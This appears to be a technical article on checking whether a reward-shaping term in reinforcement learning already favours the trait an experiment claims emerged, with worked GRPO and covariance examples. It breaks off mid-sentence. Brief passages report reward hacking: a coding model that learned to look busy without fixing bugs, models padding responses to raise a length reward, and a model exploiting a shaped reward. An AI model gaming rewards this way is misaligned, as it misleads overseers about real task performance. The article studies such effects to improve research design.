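# Auditing a reward-shaping term for correlation with the trait under study before training

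## How a shaping term can produce the trait an experiment reports

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers who train language models this way often report that the model picked up a habit during training, such as checking its own work, flattering users or overusing a phrase. But the score seldom measures only performance on the task. Developers commonly add a shaping term to speed up learning or improve style, and if that term already favoured the habit, the finding was partly built into the experiment. Researchers can check for this before the main training run by reading the scoring formula and applying it to sample responses.

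In a hypothetical experiment, a team trains a language model on logic puzzles. Each response earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.2 times a thoroughness score between 0 and 1. A second language model, the judge, assigns this score after reading the reasoning. Before training, 4% of responses contain a self-correction, a passage like "wait, let me check". After training, 37% do, and accuracy has risen from 41% to 63%. The team writes that self-correction emerged from learning to solve puzzles.

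The point for correct answers may have made self-correction more common without any help from the judge. A model that re-examines its steps catches some mistakes, so responses that include a check should be right more often, and rewarding correctness could then reinforce checking. The judge could explain the increase equally well. A judge that grades thoroughness will probably give a higher mark to a response that stops and re-examines a step, whether or not the step was wrong. In that case, the judge's grade raises self-correction and the point for correct answers raises accuracy, independently of each other. Both explanations predict the same curves for self-correction and accuracy, so a reader who has only the curves cannot tell which is right, and both effects may well contribute.

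Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, ran an experiment very close to this. Their reward was 0.8 times correctness plus 0.2 times an "exploration" score, and they reported that backtracking, verification and self-correction emerged. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the exploration score, using a prompt that listed thoroughness among the grading criteria and reserved the top mark for solvers who "repeatedly revisited or innovated their strategies". Most of their printed examples come from another version, in which the score rose with the length of the response. They openly introduced the exploration score as a way to encourage such behaviour, and by "emergent" they meant only that the model did not show it in its ordinary step-by-step answers. They tested separately whether mathematics alone would have produced the behaviour, with mixed results.

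### The parts of the experiment

A policy is the model seen as a rule for behaving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a response. The starting policy is the model just before the planned training run. The reward is the number that the training algorithm pushes up, and in the puzzle experiment it has two parts. The base reward measures the task outcome, here the point for a correct answer. A shaping term is any further component that developers add to guide or speed up learning, or to influence style, here the thoroughness score. The total reward is the weighted sum that the algorithm receives after any clipping and normalisation.

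Shaping terms are common. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them shaped the reward, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of the lane. They add that it is not always clear what counts as shaping when nobody has stated the true objective. The distinction is clear enough for puzzles, but much less clear for a chat assistant whose "outcome" is itself a learned score of what people like.

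Developers have reason to add shaping terms, because a base reward alone can fail to teach anything. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training, a coding model fixed the bug so rarely that whole groups of its attempts scored zero, which left the algorithm nothing to learn from until the developers gave partial credit. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports a subtler failure. When only final correctness was rewarded, accuracy before and after the model's correction step stayed nearly identical throughout training, because a model can earn that reward by getting the answer right the first time. A shaped reward was the obvious remedy, but the model was exploiting it after about 200 steps.

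The trait is the behaviour whose growth the experiment is meant to study, here self-correction. The trait detector is whatever decides that a response shows the trait, such as a search for the word "wait", a classifier or a human label. A bad detector can produce a finding even when the reward plays no part in it. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. As a side check, they compared language-model judges with human experts on 60 sentences from before and after a training run. The rate of genuine revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the experts' consensus, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one of the model judges.

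### How training turns a score into a habit

The step from reward to behaviour depends on the algorithm. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, the reward function scores them, and the algorithm gives response i an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

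Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a response's reward matters only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the puzzle model writes four responses to one puzzle. The judge scores three of them 0.4 for thoroughness and the fourth, which contains a self-correction, 0.8.

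| Response | Thoroughness | Advantage if response 1 is wrong and the rest are right | Advantage if all four are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.58 |
| 4, with self-correction | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.73 |

When one of the four answers is wrong, nearly all the training pressure is towards correctness, and the self-correcting response does only slightly better than the other correct ones. When all four are right, the rewards differ only because of the judge's score. Cutting that score's weight from 0.2 to 0.02 would then leave the last column unchanged, because the spread of the rewards shrinks along with the differences between them. The same holds when a puzzle is so hard that all four answers are wrong. A small weight therefore protects the experiment less than it seems to, and the protection weakens as the model improves and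 more groups come out all correct.

Most recipes also limit how far the policy moves with a KL penalty, which grows with the statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the policy and a reference policy, often the starting policy. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, so a larger β means weaker optimisation. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss rather than in the rewards it compares. The penalty discourages any change in the policy, whichever part of the reward caused it, and it can be weak. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the report that made "wait" famous as the sign of an "aha moment", DeepSeek-AI (2025) set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run.

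The algorithm can also change a trait by itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that may make incorrect responses progressively longer. A longer response is more likely to contain a "wait", so the puzzle team has a rival explanation that involves neither the puzzles nor the judge.

### Three routes from term to trait

Sometimes the shaping term measures the trait by definition. When DeepSeek-AI found its model mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. Consistent language could not then count as a discovery, and DeepSeek-AI did not present it as one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, a method that rewards self-correction just as directly. The model answers each problem twice, and the second answer scores 1 if right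 and 0 if wrong, plus a bonus of α times the change in score from the first answer. With α at 10, the value in the experiments, changing a wrong answer to a right one scores 11, repeating a right answer scores 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −10.

More often the term measures something that is only correlated with the trait. The thoroughness score does this, and so does Ye and colleagues' length score, which was −C divided by the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). With C at 1,000, the value in their list of settings, lengthening a response from 500 tokens to 1,000 added 0.2 to the weighted reward before normalisation, a quarter of the reward for a correct answer. Backtracking uses tokens, so the formula indirectly rewards it. The formula also rewards padding, and Ye and colleagues found that in many cases their models learned to increase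 the length reward by repeating themselves. Such a correlation therefore encourages the trait but does not guarantee that it will appear. The partial credit in *What Broke & Why* rewarded editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff, and the model learned to look busy without fixing the bugs. In a study of whether coding models learn to run tests, the same term would have measured the trait directly. Whether a term measures the trait or only something correlated with it depends on which trait is being studied, so an audit has to be redone when the research question changes.

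The remaining route is through training data. A term rewards the trait in one setting, developers keep the resulting outputs, and those outputs become training text for another model or a later stage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rewarded verbal tic that spread beyond its setting and turned up in later fine-tuning data. Such reuse is common. The full DeepSeek-R1 recipe, for example, follows a round of reinforcement learning with a round of fine-tuning on selected outputs. If the puzzle team drops the judge and trains on correctness alone, but starts from a model fine-tuned on transcripts of the earlier run, the self-correction may still come from the judge even though the new reward formula has no shaping term.

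Kou and colleagues supply good evidence for the second half of this route. Of 14 base models that did not use "wait", 13 began using it after developers fine-tuned them on reasoning transcripts. Kou and colleagues did not investigate whether a shaping term had put the word into those transcripts. Once a model used the word, reinforcement learning could make it more frequent or eliminate it, depending on the training recipe. In one released run of the open model OLMo-3, the rate rose from 4.9 to 12.4 uses per 1,000 tokens. But when Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to use the word and then trained it with their own GRPO recipe, the rate fell from 7.52 uses per 1,000 tokens to none in three million tokens.

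### What "built in" means

A finding is built into the reward to the extent that the shaping term would have rewarded the trait regardless of what the base reward did. Only training can show how much of the trait's growth depended on the term.

SCoRe uses a bonus that directly rewards self-correction. When the researchers removed the bonus and kept everything else, the model's gain from its first to its second answer fell only from 4.4 percentage points to 2.6. The untrained model had lost 11.2 points by answering again, so training improved the figure by 15.6 points with the bonus and 13.8 without it. The bonus therefore accounts for about an eighth of the change. The other seven eighths can't all be credited to the task, because an earlier stage of the method also steers the model towards correcting itself. The comparison also has no error bars.

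In a separate test, Ye and colleagues removed the exploration score and trained on correctness alone. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then showed no search behaviour, their term for backtracking, verification and similar steps. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did show it on mathematics, but not on coding. They measured search behaviour in this test by response length, which is exactly what the shaped reward had rewarded, so the contrast with the shaped runs is partly circular. They concede that the extra length was to be expected and rely instead on the backtracking in the transcripts as evidence.

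There is some reason to doubt the puzzle team's claim from the outset. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs trained on outcomes, starting from a base model that did not use "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. This suggests that a large rise in a detector built on "wait" reflects something besides the puzzles. It does not show that rewarding correctness alone never teaches self-correction, because a model can correct itself without that word.

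A rewarded trait can still be worth studying, but the reward changes what the experiment can show. To claim that self-correction arose from the task, the puzzle team needs evidence that the shaping term was not responsible. It doesn't need that evidence to claim only that the reward elicits self-correction. This more modest claim can be the more useful result, since plain multi-turn training in the SCoRe experiments did not widen the gap between first and second answers. The SCoRe paper makes the modest claim openly and says that the reward must "bias the learning problem towards self-correction". The puzzle team could do the same by changing a sentence, but to make the stronger claim it would have to check the shaping term before training.

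### The order of the checks

The team first reads the reward formula, including the judge's prompt and any normalisation, to see whether a term measures the trait or something close to it. This takes an afternoon and almost no computing. Next the team uses the shaping term to score responses with and without self-correction that nobody used to write, tune or train it, and checks whether the term gives higher scores to those with the trait. Neither step requires any training. Knox and colleagues designed their checks on the same principle, that one can evaluate a reward function independently of the algorithm that will optimise it.

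Ablations and controls come next. An ablation is a run with the shaping term removed, and a matched control is a run that is identical except for the one feature of the reward under test. Both require training, but the team can decide beforehand which runs to do, which detector to use and how large a difference would count. It can then carry out these runs at small scale before the main run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked in this order in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. Before the first of 54 runs, they settled their analysis plan and computed every forecast from samples of the current policy and how its features varied with the change in reward. Without such a commitment, a team can be tempted to choose the detector or the control after seeing which one makes the result look better.

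The last step is to publish the whole reward along with the finding. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return under both. The puzzle team would plot one curve for correctness and another for the judge's thoroughness score, next to the curve for self-correction.

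## Checking the reward formula before scoring anything

Reading the reward formula can settle some cases. The puzzle team lists every component of the total reward and notes which parts of a response (the final answer, the reasoning, the tool calls or the length) can change each one's value. It then checks the list for overlap with the trait detector's definition. The detector may count a word that a rule rewards, the detector and a reward component may both depend on a feature such as length, or a judge's prompt may describe the trait.

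A component's inputs limit the effects it could have had. If a component depends only on the prompt and the final answer, two responses to the same prompt with the same answer get the same score from it, even if their reasoning differs. It can still make self-correction more common, but only through the answers that self-correction changes. This follows from the formula, so no sample of responses could disprove it.

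The list must include everything that enters the total reward or the training loss, even parts that the developers would not call a reward. Researchers do not always report reward shaping in their papers, as Knox and colleagues observed in the driving literature, so the training code is a better source than the paper.

### The puzzle reward, component by component

Suppose the team's detector is a classifier that flags any passage where the model revisits an earlier step. The judge's prompt reads: "Rate from 0 to 1 how thorough the reasoning is. A thorough solver considers alternatives and checks its work." The training code also cuts off every response at 4,000 tokens, and a response that has no answer by then counts as wrong.

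| Component | What it can read | Overlap with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, 0 or 1 | The final answer | None, though a check can change the answer |
| Thoroughness, weight 0.2 | All of the reasoning | The judge's prompt names the trait |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | Length | Checks use tokens, so the cut-off works against the trait |
| Group normalisation | The rewards of the whole group | None, but it magnifies the thoroughness score when the answers tie |

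Even the correctness point needs checking, because a program has to find the final answer in the text. If the program takes the last answer given, a model can earn the point by correcting a wrong answer, but if it takes the first, a correction that comes after the answer earns nothing. A program that accepts any matching answer is worse, since the model could earn the point by offering several answers, and the detector might well flag the switches between them as self-correction.

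The judge's prompt is the easy part to check. "Checks its work" is close to a definition of the trait, so the team knows before scoring any responses that it cannot credit the rise in self-correction to the puzzles without further evidence. Deleting the phrase may not help much, since a judge of thoroughness would probably still reward checks. Replacing the classifier with a search for the word "wait" would remove the shared wording, but it wouldn't help either, because the judge would still give the same marks.

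Once the phrase is gone, checking the formula is no longer enough, because the rest of the component is a learned model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models (models trained to score responses) on short and long versions of correct answers. All of them had a significant length bias, but the direction varied. An older model could not tell right answers from wrong ones at their normal length, yet it preferred the right ones at a high rate when they were verbose. Several newer models penalised verbosity. A team that knew only that its reward included "a quality score" could not have predicted the direction of its own model's bias.

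### Potential-based shaping

For one family of shaping terms, the formula alone guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified this family in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, after simpler bonuses had caused problems for others. Randløv and Alstrøm had rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it learned to circle its starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a numerical example. The agent loses 1 point per step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point from every round trip and does best by never reaching the goal.

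The remedy is to give each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is, and to reward the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward now adds a bonus of 3 and a step back subtracts it, so a round trip totals −2 points, the same as with no bonus.

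The same cancellation happens over any path. For an episode of three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and if every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot affect this amount, because it depends only on where the episode began. All policies therefore lose the same amount from a given starting state, which preserves their whole ranking, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Similarly, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.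 Without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best.

A reader of the formula should check the guarantee's conditions. Final states need a potential of zero. Otherwise, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the episode ended and can change the optimal policy. The classical result also requires a fixed potential and a task reward that remains in place. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates this case from methods that replace the task reward with a learned reward model, as in training on human preferences. For those methods, invariance with respect to the original task is undefined unless someone explicitly links the two rewards.

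### What is left of the guarantee for single responses

In the puzzle experiment the episode ends after a single action, the response. The final potential is zero, so the formula shrinks to

F = γ · 0 − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt)

A potential-based term lowers the reward of every response to the same puzzle by the same amount. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean reward, and the constant doesn't affect the standard deviation. The term therefore leaves every advantage unchanged, so it can neither favour self-correction nor help the model learn.

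The thoroughness score differs between responses to the same puzzle, so it cannot have this form. Defining thoroughness as the potential of the finished response would break the rule about final states. The shaping term would still be the judge's thoroughness score, only multiplied by γ and with a constant subtracted.

Potentials can be of some use if developers treat each token as a separate action. *Length Value Model* (2026) does this with a pretrained model of response length. The shaping rewards telescope over the tokens, so they do not directly reward short responses. They only spread information about the ending over the decisions that led to it. An algorithm that credits tokens individually can use that information. If an algorithm instead adds the token rewards into one score per response, with γ at 1, the shaping rewards sum to a constant, which cancels as before.

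To be useful for whole responses, a shaping term must give different scores to responses that the base reward would score alike, which the guarantee rules out. The term need not harm task performance. In the puzzle experiment it adds at most 0.2, so a right response always outscores a wrong one to the same puzzle. But among right responses, the one the judge rates most thorough gets the highest reward. The base reward has many optimal policies, some with self-correction and some without, and the judge's score determines which of them earn the highest total reward.

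The model is also not certain to answer correctly, so it could increase its expected reward by giving up some accuracy for thoroughness. A policy that raised its average thoroughness from 0.4 to 0.8 would gain 0.08 in reward. It could lose almost 8 percentage points of accuracy and still earn more reward overall.

Limiting how often the model can collect a bonus does not restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time milestone bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which course of action scores best. Repeated bonuses are a bigger problem because they can favour longer episodes. If the puzzle team gave a bonus once per response for a check, the model would have reason to include one even when it wasn't needed. Rewarding every "wait" would give it reason to keep writing.

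### Invariant shaping can still change what training reaches

If a team uses a potential-based term in a multi-step task where it isn't trivial, the theorem covers the optimal policies, but the team reports what its model did after limited training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes how such a term affects training in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. Given the same experiences, an agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. A bad potential can therefore slow learning, just as bad initial estimates can.

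In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured such effects in small grid worlds, using 160 runs with conditions and tests fixed in advance. In one task, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and touching the lava ended the episode with no reward. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance did not, and it more than doubled lava deaths early in training.

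The formula explains the deaths because the potential was negative everywhere except at final states, where it was zero, and lava is a final state. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over the whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. But early in training, an agent also responds to the immediate reward. If stepping into lava had been the trait under study, a report from early in the run would have shown more of it because of the shaping term, even though that term provably does not change the optimal policy.

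Breaking the potential form did far more damage. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat, much like the bicycle bonus. An agent could earn about as much by shuttling between two squares as by reaching the goal, and none of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. So the guarantee is worth having where it is available, though it does not replace a comparison run.

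### Shaped rewards and invented languages

Researchers who study emergent communication have faced this problem. They train agents that must exchange signals to solve a task, then examine the language that develops. A shaping term can change the language they want to measure.

Brendon Boldt, Yonatan Bisk and David Mortensen made this argument in *Shaped Rewards Bias Emergent Language* (2021). They separated the base reward from shaped rewards and tested them in a simple navigation game between a sender and a receiver. *Modeling Emergent Lexicon Formation with a Self-Reinforcing Stochastic Process* (2022) describes a game of this type, in which the sender observes the receiver's position on an open plane and sends a message, and the receiver takes a step. Boldt and colleagues found that shaped rewards biased what the messages came to mean and significantly changed the language's entropy, which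 is higher when the agents use more messages and use them more evenly. Shaping could also mask the effects of other variables in the experiment, so a finding of "no effect" can be an artefact of the reward too.

A search for shared wording could easily miss a bonus that affects messages only indirectly. Suppose the receiver earns a bonus for every step towards the goal and loses it for every step away. The bonus depends only on positions, but the messages steer the receiver, so the bonus favours messages that lead to the right steps. It is also potential-based if the designers handle discounting and final states correctly. That protects less than it appears to, because many languages could guide the receiver equally well. The theorem keeps all of them optimal but does not determine which one the agents will settle on.

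People can also disagree about what a formula implies. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), a study of message lengths, one reviewer thought the finding "directly follows from the reward structure", and the reviewers disagreed about how surprising it was. If researchers write down beforehand what they expect the reward to produce, there is less to argue about afterwards.

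Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and openly rewarded communication. They added one term that encourages the speaker to send varied messages that depend on its situation. Its starting point is the mutual information between message m and the speaker's history x:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

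H is entropy, so the value is high when the messages vary overall but are predictable from what the speaker has seen. A second term encourages the listener to act differently than it would without the messages. Both terms enter the training loss, so a reader who looked only at the environment's reward would miss them.

In the first task, the speaker sees one handwritten digit, the listener sees another, and the listener must name the sum. With both added terms, all 50 runs did better than agents could without communication, compared with none of 50 runs without the terms. In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure but not reach it, and another can reach it but not easily find it. Adding the terms raised the number of runs that beat the best score without communication from 14 of 50 to 47 of 50.

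This design supports the conclusion that communication helps with the task. Eccles and colleagues judged success by the task reward, which the added terms do not contain, and they warn that most policies that maximise those terms do not earn a high task reward. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, they also replaced the speaker's messages with a constant symbol for one tunnel, and the listener reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101. The design does not support a claim that communication arises unprompted. That claim would have to rest on the runs without the added terms, where communication arose in 14 of 50 runs in Treasure Hunt and in none in the digit task. If the trait under study were the variety of the messages, the speaker's term would reward it by definition.

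One NeurIPS reviewer of *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found the baselines "too outmatched" and objected that a change in an agent's behaviour does not necessarily show that it is listening. Another described the added terms as reward shaping and complained that the paper neglected the literature on it. This reviewer also noted that the performance gain was modest in runs where the agents did communicate. Two reviewers wanted a comparison with a method by Jaques and colleagues, which rewards the speaker for influencing the listener.

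In their reply on the NeurIPS site, Eccles and colleagues said the rival method had not helped in the digit task and promised to show those results in full. Both reviewers who had asked for the comparison then leaned towards acceptance, and the meta-reviewer urged the team to include it for Treasure Hunt too, whatever the result. The published paper reports that the rival method had no successful runs in the digit task and brought no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. The override experiment partly addresses the doubt about listening, but it covers only two selected pairs of agents.

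A team that wants to claim communication arises from the task would need a design closer to the one in *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (Unger and Bruni, 2020). Unger and Bruni turned an existing grid world into a sender-receiver game and reported that standard reinforcement learning produced a shared protocol without specialised biases of this kind. They credit "proper environmental incentives" instead. Those incentives are also a design choice, so the component-by-component reading applies to the base reward of such an experiment too.

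## Why covariance with the reward predicts which traits grow

The thoroughness judge is a learned model, so the puzzle team can't tell from the judge's prompt how strongly it favours self-correction. But the team can sample responses from the starting policy, score them, and compare those that self-correct with those that don't. A trait should become more common in training if responses that show it earn more reward than other responses to the same prompt. For an idealised version of training, a formula also gives the size of the increase.

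Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this result for models trained on human preferences. They studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the derivation works for any trait that a detector can score. They write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, while the steps below use β for the KL coefficient itself.

### From reward to frequency

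For each prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, r is the total reward and E_π is an average over responses drawn from π. If π can be any distribution over responses, the best choice is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_π₀[exp(r/β)]

Each response y keeps its original probability multiplied by a weight, exp(r/β), and Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. To check that this is the best policy, solve the equation for r, which gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The objective becomes

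β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. So π\* does better than every other policy.

Now let g be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for a response without it, so that the average of g is the trait's frequency. Write w for the weight exp(r/β). With all averages taken over the starting policy, the frequency under π\* is E[gw]/E[w], and subtracting the starting frequency E[g] gives

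change in frequency = (E[gw] − E[g]E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

The numerator is simply the definition of a covariance. This is Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues, and it is exact for any β.

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, w is approximately 1 + r/β. The constant 1 doesn't affect the covariance and the denominator is close to 1, so

change in frequency ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

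Theorem 2 shows that if the covariance averaged over a set of prompts is positive, the trait becomes more common across that set for every β above some threshold. The theorem does not give the threshold's value.

For a yes/no trait the covariance has a simple form. Let p be the trait's starting frequency, r₁ the mean reward of responses with the trait and r₀ the mean reward of those without it. Then E[gr] is p·r₁ and E[r] is p·r₁ + (1−p)·r₀, so

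Cov(g, r) = p·r₁ − p·[p·r₁ + (1−p)·r₀] = p(1−p) · (r₁ − r₀)

The last factor, the reward gap, determines the direction of the change. The factor p(1−p) measures how much the responses differ in the trait. If the starting policy always or never shows the trait, this factor is zero and the trait's frequency cannot change, because reweighting cannot add responses that the policy never gives.

The covariance with the total reward is the sum of the covariances with its components, so the team can also split the forecast between them. Suppose that on one puzzle 45% of self-correcting responses are correct, compared with 40% of the others, and that the judge scores self-correcting responses 0.8 for thoroughness and the others 0.4. Correctness then contributes 0.05 to the reward gap, and the judge's score, which has a weight of 0.2, contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Under weak optimisation, the judge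 would account for 0.08/0.13, or about 62%, of the growth in self-correction on this puzzle.

### The same result for a single training step

Training may stop long before it reaches π\*. Wang and colleagues give a matching formula for one update. Suppose the update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηA), where A is its advantage and η is a step size, and then rescales. The algebra is the same as before, with exp(ηA) as the weight, and for a small step it gives

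change in frequency ≈ η · Cov(g, A)

This covariance is the selection term in an equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolutionary biology. In evolution, a heritable trait spreads if organisms that carry it tend to leave more offspring.

If the advantage is just the reward minus its mean for the prompt, Cov(g, A) equals Cov(g, r). The coefficient in front is then the step size, and β no longer appears. Wang and colleagues connect the two formulas for the simple case in which the reward is proportional to a single feature. After t steps the change is approximately

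(1 − e^(−ηβt)) / β · Cov(g, r)

Early in training, the change in the trait is close to ηt · Cov(g, r), and after many steps it approaches Cov(g, r)/β, though the paper's own training runs followed this course only in part. In both cases, the covariance alone determines the sign. To find only the direction in which the reward first pushes a trait, a team needs samples and scores, but not β or the learning rate.

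### When the first-order forecast goes wrong

If 10% of responses show a trait, and each of them scores 0.1 more than it would without the trait, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. With β at 0.5, the first-order forecast is a rise of 0.009/0.5 = 0.018, from 10% to 11.8%. The exact calculation multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(0.1/β). The odds start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.22, which gives 11.9%. With β at 0.05, the forecast is 28%, but the odds grow by a factor of 7.39 and the exact value is 45%.

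The first-order forecast is too low because the covariance changes as the policy changes. Shapira and colleagues show that as 1/β gradually increases, the trait's frequency rises at a rate equal to the covariance under the current policy. That covariance is 0.009 at the start and 0.025 by the time 45% of responses show the trait, but the forecast uses 0.009 throughout. Since p(1−p) is largest at 50%, growth speeds up until half the responses have the trait and then slows down. For a trait that is already common at the start, the forecast is therefore too high.

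Strong optimisation can also change how much of the growth comes from each component of the reward. On the puzzle above, with self-correction starting at 4% and β at 0.05, the first-order forecast is a rise of 3.8 percentage points from correctness and 6.1 from the judge. But at this β a right answer gets e²⁰ times the weight of a wrong one, nearly 500 million, so practically every answer under the optimal policy is right. Correctness can then multiply the odds of self-correction only by 45/40, the ratio of the two success rates. If the judge's bonus is the same for every self-correcting response, it multiplies the odds by e^1.6, or about 5. Correctness alone would raise self-correction from 4% to 4.5%, and the judge alone would raise it to 17%. Once all the answers are right, only the judge's bonus still distinguishes between responses, so the first-order split attributes too much of the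 growth to correctness.

Rare, very high scores can reverse the direction of the change in a trait. The exact change has the same sign as the difference between the mean of exp(r/β) among responses with the trait and its mean among those without. As β shrinks, the largest rewards in each group dominate its mean. Suppose the trait again starts at 10% and responses with it always score 0.1, while the others score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 0.5. The mean reward gap is 0.095 in favour of the trait, and with β at 0.5 the trait grows to 11.8%. With β at 0.05, a response scoring 0.5 has about 3,000 times the weight of one scoring 0.1, and the trait falls to 0.4%, compared with a first-order forecast of 27%.

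A trait with a lower average score can also grow because a few of its examples score extremely well. The team should look at the highest scores as well as the means, but a small sample may not contain them. In the example, a sample of 16 responses would include no high scorers about 87% of the time.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection draws N responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, and the change in frequency has an exact formula here too. For each response y, let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than y. For y to be selected, it must occupy one of the N places and the other N − 1 draws must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by N · U(y)^(N−1). This leads to Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues:

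change in frequency = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Suppose 10% of responses show the trait and these outscore all the others. With N = 4, the selected response lacks the trait only if all four draws lack it, which has probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. The trait's frequency therefore rises from 10% to 34%. If responses with the trait are instead spread evenly over the top half of the ranking, the frequency rises to 19% with N = 4 and can't exceed 20% for any N, because a fifth of the responses at every level of the top half have the trait.

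Only the ranking of the responses matters in this formula, so a bonus of 0.001 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.1 if it puts them in the same order. The proof assumes that exactly one response has the highest reward, which is often false when the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness alone. If many responses tie, the team can simulate the selection directly and break ties at random.

### Only differences within a prompt count

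The optimal policy reweights the responses to each prompt separately. It can shift probability between answers to the same puzzle but not from one puzzle to another, so the covariance has to be computed within each prompt and then averaged across prompts.

Pooling responses across puzzles can give a different result. Suppose the model writes equal numbers of responses to an easy puzzle and a hard one. The judge scores every response to the easy puzzle 0.3 for thoroughness and every response to the hard puzzle 0.7, and the model corrects itself in 10% of the easy-puzzle responses and 50% of the hard-puzzle responses. When pooled, self-correcting responses average 0.63 and the others average 0.44. Yet the judge gives the model no incentive to self-correct, because all responses to the same puzzle get the same score.

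The pooled covariance is the sum of the average within-prompt covariance and the covariance between the prompts' mean rewards and their trait frequencies. GRPO removes the second part when it subtracts the group mean. That part can also hide a real incentive. For example, models may check their work more on hard puzzles and still get them wrong more often, so pooled data could link self-correction to wrong answers even if checking helps on every puzzle.

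### Dividing by the group's spread can cancel a small weight

In the earlier group of four right answers, cutting the judge's weight changed nothing, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards. Wang and colleagues show that the one-step formula then uses Cov(g, r/s). Because s differs from group to group, the same bonus can have very different effects.

Take a group of eight correct answers to one puzzle, two of which show the trait, and let the shaping term add a bonus b to those two. The group's mean is 1 + 0.25b and its standard deviation is 0.433b. The advantages are

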